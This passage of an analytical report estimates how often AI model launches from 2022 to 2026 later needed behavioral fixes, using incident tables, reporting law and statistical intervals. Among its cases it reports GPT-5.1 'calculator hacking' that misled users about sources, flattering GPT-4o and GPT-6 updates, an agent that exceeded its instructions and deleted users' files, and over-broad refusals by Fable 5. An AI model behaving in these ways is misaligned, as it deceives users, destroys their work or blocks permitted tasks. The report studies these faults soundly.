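| GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, November 2025 | 1 | No sign | It misled users about where answers came from |
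| Goblins, from November 2025 | 0 | No sign at first | Harmless metaphors |
| Grok's edited photographs, December 2025 | 3 | Unclear | Sexualized images of real people, including children |
| GPT-5.2's shortened thinking, January 2026* | 1 | No sign | Less reasoning than users had chosen |
| Voice mode's repeated instructions, January 2026 | 0 | No sign | It recited users' own settings to them |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's tone, January to March 2026 | 0 | No sign | Users found it preachy |
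| GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers, March 2026 | 0 | No sign | Irritating phrases |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026* | 1 | Disclosed | Weaker work on hard tasks |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026* | 1 | No sign | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026* | 1 | No sign | A small drop on one evaluation |
| GPT-5.5 Instant's long answers, May 2026 | 0 | No sign | Too many words and bullet points |
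| GPT-5.5 Instant's stubbornness, June 2026 | 1 | No sign | It repeated its approach when users objected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions, July 2026 | 2 | Disclosed | Confirmed loss of files |
| GPT-6's flattery, October 2026 | 1 | No sign | Less candor, with no harm shown |

The table leaves out unconfirmed complaints, changes that OpenAI presented as neutral, and harm from unreleased models. It also leaves out the posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, because it isn't clear that a public model wrote them. It includes some cases, such as Bing Chat and o4-mini, that don't belong in a rate for flagship launches.

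| Level | Product-layer faults | All other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | 31 |

Eight of the 31 cases (26%) are serious, meaning level 2 or 3. If Google and xAI described their fixes as fully as OpenAI does, the table would probably have more rows at levels 0 and 1, and the serious share would fall.

Three of the eight serious cases show "no sign" that the developer knew of the problem earlier. Two of these are product-layer faults in Grok, and the third is Replit's. Of the other five, OpenAI's testers had noticed one, OpenAI had disclosed the general tendency behind another, and three are unclear. So no case yet clearly shows a serious fault in a flagship model's weights that took one of the five main developers completely by surprise. The unclear cases could change that, since two of them involve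 OpenAI and xAI.

### Disputed grades

Level 2 seems right for the flattering GPT-4o update, which was public for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported mental health crises and deaths that would support level 3, but those crises happened over months and may have had other causes. If the row covered everything that made GPT-4o flattering between March and August 2025, there would be a good case for level 3.

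The main dispute about Grok's images is whether the case belongs in the table. One reason to include it is that xAI's own rules prohibited the images, and the people in them had not consented. One could still call it misuse by people rather than misbehavior by a model, because users asked for the images, but that would leave no level 3 cases. The harm would be widespread even if the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million images were ten times too high.

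GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions are graded level 2. OpenAI confirmed that they happened. Some people would lower the grade to level 1 because most of the known victims had turned off Codex's protections and OpenAI called the behavior an honest mistake, but neither point reduces the damage. Others could argue for level 3, since losing a computer's files or a live database can be grave for the person concerned. But it isn't clear how much data was permanently lost, and one of the three named developers had backups.

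Disputes between levels 1 and 2 matter more than those between levels 2 and 3, because they change the number of serious problems. GPT-5's responses to people in distress are the best example. On October 3, 2025, eight weeks after launching GPT-5, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, with advice from mental health experts, to recognize signs of distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI had already been sending sensitive parts of conversations to its slower reasoning models. After the update, it said that GPT-5 Instant "now performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions, which implies that Instant had previously done worse.

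OpenAI didn't say how much worse, or describe anyone who had come to harm. It also added delusions and mania to the Model Spec's guidance only on October 27, so the written rule for those conditions came after the fix. Level 1 is therefore defensible, but level 2 seems better because the Model Spec already covered self-harm, and a poor answer to someone in crisis is more dangerous than most poor answers.

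Three level 1 cases could count as serious. Calculator hacking was a kind of deception, and someone might rely on a source that the model never consulted. The content flags on o4-mini may have marked harmful answers. Gemini's refusals to draw white people treated people differently by race. Counting all three would raise the number of serious cases from eight to 11. Rating GPT-5's responses to distress lower and removing Grok's photographs from the table would instead reduce it to six.

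### Severity and exposure

How badly a fault affects each person is separate from how many people it affects. The 2023 CSET report *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left both severity and spread for later versions of its framework, as two factors to combine. The four-level scale mixes the two, because "widespread" harm can put a case at level 3 even if each person suffers only moderately.

A mild fault that affects many people can waste more time than a severe one that affects few, as two faults in coding agents illustrate. In August 2025, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong server, which is a level 1 fault. If there were a million users at the time and each affected person lost ten minutes to bad answers, 300,000 people would have lost 50,000 hours in total. If Sol deleted 100 people's files, a level 2 fault, and each person needed 40 hours to rebuild what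 they had lost, the total would be 4,000 hours. On these invented figures, the milder fault wasted more than 12 times as much time.

Few people would consider the routing bug worse, because losing ten minutes is an annoyance, while losing 40 hours can mean a missed deadline, and some files can't be recovered at all. Someone deciding whether to give an agent full access to their computer needs to know how likely and how bad the worst outcome is. A regulator comparing two products also needs to know the total harm. The severity levels mainly help with the first decision. Developers could supply the missing exposure figures, but they seldom do.

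The MIT tracker has a similar limitation. It rates one incident at a time, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up across many events.

### What the law counts

Legal definitions are stricter than level 2 because they mostly require harm to have happened. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California followed in September.

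| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
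| Publication | None scheduled | Anonymized annual totals from January 1, 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2, 2025, *Article 55* has required developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track and report such incidents.

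According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report must identify the model and the victims and describe the chain of events. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, adds the root cause and any related patterns found in monitoring, including near misses.

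Those reports would be an excellent source for a base rate, but Article 55 places them under the Act's confidentiality rules. Wei and Heim's review of other industries suggests that companies are less willing to share what went wrong if the recipient can also fine them. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to report.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act will separately require providers of high-risk systems, such as those in certain regulated products, to report serious incidents, generally to national authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which would describe almost every case in the table. Providers must report such behavior only if it causes serious harm. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in July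 2026 postponed the obligations to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

Ignoring dates, one of the 31 cases would probably meet the EU definition. Grok's edits used photographs of identifiable people without their consent, so they very likely infringed rights that EU law protects. Four more are arguable:

- GPT-4o's flattery, if it contributed to any of the crises.
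- Grok's antisemitic posts, if they breached an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights.
- The deletions by Replit's agent and by GPT-5.6 Sol, if lost data counts as serious harm to property.

Only Grok's edits and Sol's deletions happened after the reporting duty began. GPT-5's responses to people in distress would also count if someone could show that a poor response had seriously harmed a person's health.

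A repeat of Grok's edits would now be easier to classify. According to Orrick, since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't designed to make such images, if the images are foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

None of the 31 cases would clearly qualify in California. SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

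- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This is a high threshold, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes. Sol's deletions might count as a loss of control, which the law doesn't define, but they injured nobody. GPT-4o's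 flattery came before the law took effect and would not normally be called a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models is closer to what the legislators had in mind, but the base rate excludes it.

People can't use public records requests to obtain the reports that companies send to California. According to CalMatters (2025), even state lawmakers may receive redacted versions. The State of California's calendar entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first annual report to the Legislature. That report will contain only anonymized totals, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident to a launch. It could also correctly list no incidents for 2026, even though 11 of these 31 cases began or came to light that year.

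## How many launches later needed a behavioral fix

The five main developers made about 52 qualifying launches from November 2022 to November 2026. Eight of them (15%) led to a confirmed behavioral problem or a behavioral fix. Two of the eight involved a serious problem, and it is unclear whether either problem surprised the developer. The 15% is probably too low, because six of the eight launches were OpenAI's and OpenAI discloses more of its faults than its competitors do.

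### The launches

| Developer | 2022–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT), GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o, o1-preview | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 | Opus 3, Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 16 |
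| Google | LaMDA (in Bard), PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Pro | 10 |
| xAI | Grok-1 | Grok-1.5, Grok-2 | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | None listed | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 17 | 14 | 52 |

The developers' own descriptions are enough to decide most of the hard cases. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe Sonnet 4.5 as having "the highest intelligence across most tasks", so it qualifies even though the more expensive Opus 4.1 was still on sale. Fable 5 qualifies because Anthropic said at its launch in June 2026 that its capabilities exceeded those of any model the company had made generally available. Opus 5 doesn't qualify, because Anthropic's app notes said only that it came close to Fable 5 at half the price.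 GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't qualify either, because OpenAI marketed it as offering "near-Astra intelligence".

A preview and its finished version count as one launch, as with o1-preview and o1. The same applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, according to Apidog's *Google Gemini API*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 separately, but this report counts them as one launch and its updates. The improved Sonnet 3.5 of October 2024 kept its name, so it counts as a snapshot update. Mythos 5 has no separate entry because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, it shares an underlying model with Fable 5 and only approved customers can use it.

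No single record has all the launch dates. OpenAI's model notes lack launch entries for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the traffic samples Williams and colleagues used for those models begin on November 12 and December 11, 2025, respectively. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the GPT-6 Astra release to September 3, 2026, and Releasebot puts GPT-6.2 Astra's in mid-November.

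The Google, xAI and Meta rows are less reliable than the other two, especially for 2026. The list probably omits some later versions of Grok and any flagship that Meta released after Llama 4. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* refer to "Gemini 3.5 Pro and later models", and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* mention Gemini 4 on December 3, so Gemini 4, which the list leaves out, may have launched just inside or just outside the window.

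### The three rates

These are the eight launches with a confirmed problem:

- GPT-4 Turbo, which left programs unfinished.
- Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google launched in the same month that its app produced the historically false pictures.
- Grok 4, which searched for Elon Musk's opinions.
- GPT-5, which users found too reserved and which responded poorly to people in distress.
- GPT-5.1, with its calculator hacking and the first of the goblins.
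- GPT-5.2, which users found preachy.
- GPT-5.4, with many more goblins.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted files.

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had serious problems. OpenAI had warned that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to exceed its instructions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its staff had seen GPT-5's weakness with people in distress. The third rate, for serious problems unknown before release, is therefore zero in 52 if it counts only cases with no sign of earlier knowledge, and one in 52 if we assume OpenAI didn't know about GPT-5's weakness.

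The eight launches account for nine of the 31 rows in the case table. Of the other 22, ten are product-layer faults, two belong to Microsoft and Replit, five came with an update or feature rather than a launch, and five affected smaller or specialized models.

Applying the rule about smaller models takes some judgment. GPT-5's problems were mostly in its Instant version, which is not its most capable part. They count because OpenAI launched GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system", so Instant was part of the flagship that most people used. The same applies to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant were released separately from any flagship, so their problems with teaser phrases and bullet points don't count.

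### What 52 launches can support

A rate from a small sample could easily have come out differently by luck. A confidence interval shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with the count. The usual textbook version takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This method works badly here. For one problem in four launches, it gives a range of −17% to 67%, and for zero problems in 52 launches it gives exactly 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the next launch cannot have a problem.

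The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It asks which true rates p would make the observed rate unsurprising, meaning within z standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error from p itself. Solving for p gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Williams and colleagues knew of one significant new misalignment in four deployments, so p̂ is 0.25 and n is 4. The numerator of the Wilson formula is 0.730 ± 0.641 and the denominator is 1.960, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 70%. The study by itself is therefore compatible both with new misalignments being rare and with their appearing in most launches.

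With 52 launches the intervals are narrower:

| Rate | Launches | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavioral problem or fix | 8 of 52 | 15% | 8% to 28% |
| Serious problem | 2 of 52 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| Serious, with no sign that the developer knew | 0 of 52 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| The same, if the unclear case (GPT-5) counts | 1 of 52 | 2% | 0.3% to 10% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether a developer could unknowingly launch a model with a serious fault. Zero cases in 52 launches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, or one launch in 15.

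Waiting for more launches would not help much. Estimating a 15% rate to within five percentage points requires about 200 launches, and the five developers make about 16 a year, so reaching that number would take nine more years. By then the early launches would be weak evidence about current models.

These intervals account only for random variation. They depend on the assumptions that every recorded problem is real and that every other launch had no problems, and the second assumption is plainly wrong. If developers hid half of their problems, the interval would be just as narrow but centered on the wrong number.

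### Updates and product-layer faults

OpenAI rolled back one of the 13 snapshot updates announced in its model notes (8%, with a Wilson interval of 1% to 33%). That update, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, was also the only one of the 13 that led to a known serious problem, and testers had noticed something odd before its release. OpenAI also rolled back an o4-mini update, which isn't among the 13 because OpenAI didn't announce its release.

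The rate looks higher for the updates most likely to change a model's manner. OpenAI counted five major GPT-4o updates focused on personality and helpfulness between the launch and May 2025. One of the five (20%) needed a behavioral fix, or two (40%) if Sam Altman was right that the last couple of updates were both too flattering. With so few updates, neither figure is much use for predicting whether the next one will need a fix.

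Product-layer faults have no natural denominator, because a developer can change a server setting on any day. The case table lists ten, including two serious ones, both involving Grok. All ten began or came to light between May 2025 and April 2026, nearly one a month, after none in the previous two and a half years. The increase is probably due to developers starting to publish accounts of such faults, since it isn't believable that five companies ran their servers and wrote their system prompts without a mistake until May 2025.

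If each flagship affected by these faults also counts as a launch that went wrong, Grok 3, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are added and the launch rate rises to 13 in 52. That is 25%, which happens to match the rate of one in four, but its interval is 15% to 38% instead of 5% to 70%.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If two-ninths of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about two-ninths of all the fish. The same method can estimate the total number of problems from two lists of them, with each list treated as a catch.

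The first list comes from OpenAI's model notes, which describe ten corrections since July 2024. Two of them concern GPT-5.2's tone, so the list has nine separate problems. The second list has five OpenAI problems from the same period that newspapers, bloggers or incident databases recorded: GPT-4o's flattery, GPT-5's reserved manner, GPT-5.2's tone, the goblins and GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions. GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.2's tone are on both lists.

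Simple proportion would put the total at 9 × 5 / 2, or 22.5. That formula tends to overshoot when the numbers are small, and it breaks down completely if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version corrects for this:

(a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1

Here a and b are the sizes of the two lists and c is the number of problems on both. With a = 9, b = 5 and c = 2, the estimate is 10 × 6 / 3 − 1 = 19 problems. The lists contain 12 distinct problems, so they would have missed about seven.

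This estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is about six, and a single judgment about what belongs on a list can change it considerably. If the New York Times report on ChatGPT users in mental health crises counts as press coverage of GPT-5's responses to people in distress, b becomes 6, c becomes 3 and the estimate falls to 16.5. If Entrepreneur's story about GPT-5.2's tone doesn't count as an independent discovery, because OpenAI was already advertising a replacement, b becomes 4, c becomes 1 and the estimate rises to 24. A small overlap always makes the estimate this sensitive, because the divisor is c + 1, and going from two shared cases to one cuts that divisor by a third.

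The method also has a deeper flaw that more data would not fix. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a problem more likely to be on the other, but OpenAI reads the news and journalists read OpenAI's notes. Suppose a developer's models have 100 faults, and each list independently picks up 30. The lists should share about nine, and Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 95, close to the true total. Now suppose half the faults are too subtle for either list ever to include, and each list still picks up 30 from the other half. The overlap rises to about 18 and the estimate falls to 50, which is the number of visible faults and includes none of the hidden ones.

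Lists can also cover different kinds of problems, which has the opposite effect, making the overlap too small and the estimate too high. For example, reporters ignore problems with bullet points, while the model notes omit the goblins and the deleted files.

OpenAI's other records, which are its app notes, its postmortems and the traffic study, provide a partial check. They add five problems from the same period: calculator hacking, two faults in GPT-5-Codex, voice mode repeating users' instructions, and GPT-5.5 Instant's stubbornness. That makes 17 known problems. If the true total were 19, only two would remain undiscovered, which seems far too few for models with so many users, so 19 is probably a low estimate for OpenAI.

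It also can't be converted into the share of launches that went wrong, because some of the missing problems would belong to small models or updates, and others to launches already counted.

### How far the rates move

The table changes one decision at a time. The last column gives a range where it is unclear what the developer knew.

| Version of the count | Any problem | Serious | Serious and unknown |
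|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 8 of 52 (15%) | 2 (4%) | 0 to 1 |
| Without problems that were only a nuisance | 6 of 52 (12%) | 2 (4%) | 0 to 1 |
| Without Gemini's pictures, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 5 of 52 (10%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| With faults in smaller models of the same generation | 10 of 52 (19%) | 2 (4%) | 0 to 1 |
| With five disputed cases | 13 of 52 (25%) | 5 (10%) | 0 to 3 |
| With product-layer faults | 13 of 52 (25%) | 3 (6%) | 1 to 2 |
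| With all of these additions | 19 of 52 (37%) | 6 (12%) | 1 to 4 |

The third row is for readers who think problems in a separate image model or an Instant version shouldn't count against a flagship. The fourth row counts GPT-5.5 Instant's faults against GPT-5.5, and the flattery of the cheaper GPT-6 models against GPT-6 Astra.

Three of the five disputed cases are serious. Bing Chat's hostility counts if the fault lay in GPT-4. The GPT-4o update counts if a model's record includes every later problem under its name. Grok's edited photographs count if they are attributed to Grok 4.1, the newest Grok at the time. A fourth disputed case is GPT-5.5's goblins, which staff had already spotted in testing.

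The fifth case is Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew from every customer on June 12, 2026, three days after launching it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and that the company could comply only by disabling it for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. The company began restoring access on July 1.

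The main count excludes this case as a jailbreak. But the jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Many programmers ask for that with no hostile purpose, so the case doesn't fit well under an exclusion meant for determined adversaries. On the other hand, only Anthropic's account is public, and according to that account, competitors' models could also do everything the model did.

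Changing the list of launches has less effect. Adding ten launches without known problems lowers the main rate from 15% to 13%. This allows for the missing Grok versions, Gemini 4 and near-flagships such as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Removing five doubtful entries instead (GPT-4.5, Claude 2.1, Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Grok-1.5) raises the main rate from 15% to 17%. The serious rate stays between 3% and 4% in both cases.

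Dropping a whole developer can change the results much more. Without OpenAI, the rate is 2 in 37, or 5%, with no serious problems. OpenAI's own rate is 6 in 15, or 40%, with two serious problems (13%). Dropping any of the other four developers leaves the overall rate between 16% and 22%.

### Models from one family

Successive launches such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are hardly independent, although the Wilson formula treats them that way. Developers reuse training data, reward signals and tests from one model to the next. The same reward, for example, produced the goblins in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Good training recipes also carry over, so one clean launch makes another more likely.

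Anthropic sends Fable 5 users' queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, an older model, so a fault in Opus 4.8 could look like a fault in Fable 5.

A crude remedy is to group models by developer and leading version number, counting o1 and o3 as one family. The 52 launches then form 22 families, and four of them (GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 1 and Grok 4) include at least one launch that later needed a behavioral fix. The rate is 18%, close to the rate for individual launches, but the interval widens from 8–28% to 7–39%. Five of the eight launches that needed a fix belong to the GPT-5 family.

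The interval that treats every launch as independent overstates the strength of the evidence, and the one that treats each family as a single observation ignores real differences within a family, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Larger families also have more chances to contain a failure. The four deployments in Williams and colleagues' study all come from the GPT-5 family, so even 5% to 70% may be too narrow for launches in general.

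### Comparing developers

| Developer | Launches with a known problem | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| Anthropic | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% to 19% |
| Google | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| xAI | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3% to 51% |
| Meta | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 49% |

Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. If each of Anthropic's 16 launches had an independent 40% chance of producing a known problem, the chance of none doing so would be about 0.03%. The gap probably exists partly because Anthropic's models behave better and partly because fewer of their faults become public.

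There is good evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic's app notes from August 2025 to November 2026 list launches and features in detail but no behavioral fixes, while OpenAI's equivalent notes list several. Anthropic launched nine flagships in that time, and it very likely retrained a model or edited a prompt at least once to correct how a model behaved.

The developers also disclose similar faults at different times. GPT-5 counts as a serious case because OpenAI corrected its responses to people in distress eight weeks after launch. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model discussed suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to its app's system prompt had largely fixed them. Fable 5 doesn't count because Anthropic found and documented the fault itself, for which it deserves credit. But programmers who call the model directly don't get the app's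 prompt, so the fault may have remained in the products they built.

Overcautious refusals are another possible gap in Anthropic's record. In its June 2026 statement, the company acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. In September it resumed charging customers for certain early refusals in three categories where it measured few false positives. It continued to waive the charge in the other categories, which suggests that refusals of harmless requests were still fairly common in them. These refusals don't count as a case here because Anthropic made the safeguards broad on purpose, but a broader definition would include them.

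The number of users also affects the comparison. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude for most of this period, so its rare faults were more likely to surface. Meta's record is the least informative because it covers only four launches and because many people ran Llama on their own computers or through other companies, where Meta would not have seen their complaints.

Ranking developers by these rates would therefore be unfair. The table is more useful for estimating how many problems go unrecorded. OpenAI promised fuller disclosure after the GPT-4o rollback, and five of its eight flagship launches since then (63%, with an interval of 31% to 86%) have had a known problem. At the same rate, about 23 of the other developers' 37 launches would have had problems, instead of the two known. Nobody can show that this happened, and six of the eight OpenAI launches come from a single problem-prone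 model family. But for mild problems, a rate from the best-documented launches is a more sensible starting point than an average that counts every launch without a reported problem as problem-free.

### No clear trend

| Year of launch | All five developers | OpenAI | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 8 |
| 2024 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 8 |
| 2025 | 4 of 17 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 12 |
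| 2026 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 21 launches through 2024 (10%) later needed a behavioral fix, compared with 6 of the 31 launches in 2025 and 2026 (19%). The increase could be due to chance. If the eight problems had been spread at random across all 52 launches, at least six would have fallen in the later period about 29% of the time.

OpenAI also accounts for the entire rise. Its share of launches that later needed a fix went from 1 in 5 to 5 in 10, while the share for the other four developers combined barely changed, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 21. All five of OpenAI's later failures came after it promised to announce even subtle changes, so the timing is at least as consistent with better disclosure as with worse models.

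Agents that run commands can destroy files, which a 2023 chatbot couldn't do, so the worst likely outcome of a bad launch is now more severe. Developers have added tests for flattery and now simulate launches in advance, which should prevent some problems. Models from fall 2026 have been in use for only weeks or months, so their rate is likely to rise as more faults are found. Two serious cases in four years are too few to show whether serious problems have become more or less common.

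## How soon problems appeared and how they were fixed

How much the rate for recent models will rise depends on how long it usually takes to discover faults. Four dates matter in each case: when the developer released the faulty version, when someone first described the fault in public, when the developer acknowledged it, and when the fix reached the last group of affected users. Of the 31 cases, 23 have usable release and fix dates. In the other eight, including Replit's deleted database and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, it is unclear when the fault began or when the developer fixed it.

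The last three columns of the table give the number of days since the release of the faulty version. A "≤" means the event happened by that day, but the exact date is uncertain. A dash means no dated public report is known, and an asterisk marks a product-layer fault.

| Case | Level | Faulty version released | Public report | Acknowledged | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility | 2 | Feb 7, 2023 | ≤7 | ≤9 | 10 |
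| GPT-4o's flattery | 2 | Apr 24, 2025 | ≤3 | ≤5 | 5 |
| Grok's "white genocide" remarks* | 2 | May 14, 2025 | 0 | ≤1 | ≤1 |
| Grok's praise of Hitler* | 2 | Jul 8, 2025 | 0 | ≤4 | <1 |
| GPT-5 Instant's responses to distress | 2 | Aug 7, 2025 | – | ≤57 | 57 |
| Grok's edited photographs | 3 | About Dec 25, 2025 | ≤10 | ≤15 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions | 2 | Jul 9, 2026 | 1 | 7 | ≤42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's laziness | 1 | Nov 6, 2023 | ≤24 | 31 | 80 |
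| Gemini's pictures of people | 1 | Feb 1, 2024 | 19 | ≤21 | 21 |
| o4-mini's content flags | 1 | About Jun 1, 2025 | – | ≤6 | ≤6 |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | 1 | Jul 9, 2025 | ≤6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5's reserved manner | 0 | Aug 7, 2025 | ≤8 | ≤8 | 8 |
| Claude's misrouted requests* | 1 | Aug 5, 2025 | ≤24 | 35 | ≤44 |
| Claude's stray characters* | 1 | Aug 25, 2025 | – | 23 | 8 |
| Claude's dropped tokens* | 1 | Aug 25, 2025 | – | 15 | 18 |
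| Goblins | 0 | Nov 12, 2025 | ≤167 | 168 | About 123 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's tone | 0 | Dec 11, 2025 | ≤82 | ≤82 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2's shortened thinking* | 1 | Jan 10, 2026 | – | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers | 0 | Mar 3, 2026 | – | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Code's lower effort* | 1 | Mar 4, 2026 | ≤34 | ≤34 | About 48 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning* | 1 | Mar 26, 2026 | – | 28 | 15 |
| Claude Code's length limit* | 1 | Apr 16, 2026 | – | 7 | 4 |
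| GPT-6's flattery | 1 | Oct 8, 2026 | – | 21 | 21 |

The medians and ranges below treat each upper limit as the actual date, so the true delays are somewhat shorter.

| Days from release to | Serious cases | Minor cases |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | 2 (0 to 10), from 6 cases | 24 (6 to 167), from 8 cases |
| Acknowledgement | 7 (1 to 57), from 7 cases | 22 (6 to 168), from 16 cases |
| Fix | 10 (under 1 to 57), from 7 cases | 20 (4 to 123), from 16 cases |

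Without product-layer faults, the median time to a fix is 20 days for serious problems and 21 for minor ones. With those faults included, developers seem to have fixed serious problems about twice as fast as minor ones, but two of the seven serious cases are Grok faults that xAI introduced with bad instructions and removed within about a day.

Companies sometimes acknowledged a problem only after fixing it. On day 15, Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code lose its reasoning, but it didn't explain the fault until day 28, so users who had complained about forgetfulness waited nearly two weeks after the fix for confirmation. OpenAI's model notes usually acknowledge a fault on the day they announce the fix, so in those cases the acknowledgement date doesn't show when OpenAI discovered the fault.

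### Starting the clock at the faulty version

The delay was five days counting from the April 2025 update, but would be about 350 days counting from GPT-4o's launch. Fortune reports that on April 29, Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users "hopefully later today".

It isn't always clear which version first had the problem. If the March 27 update was already too flattering, as Altman conceded, the delay was 33 days. That may be an underestimate, because the rollback restored the March version. People may have used a somewhat flattering model for 133 days, until GPT-5 became the default on August 7.

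GPT-6's flattery raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes the September 2026 launch of Luna, the cheaper model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update dated October 7, the day before free users were due to start getting GPT-6. The fix came 21 days after that rollout but 37 days after Luna's launch. The table uses the shorter interval because OpenAI hasn't said whether the September version also flattered people.

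### Models that have had little time to fail

Two weeks without a problem is much weaker evidence that a model is sound than two years without one. Both observations are right-censored, meaning that follow-up stopped before any problem appeared, though one could have appeared later. Leaving such models out makes the estimated rate of problems too high, while treating them as permanently sound makes it too low.

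In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses each observation for as long as it lasts. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain it for medical researchers. Every time a problem occurs, the method calculates the share of models still under observation that got past that day without one, then multiplies these shares together:

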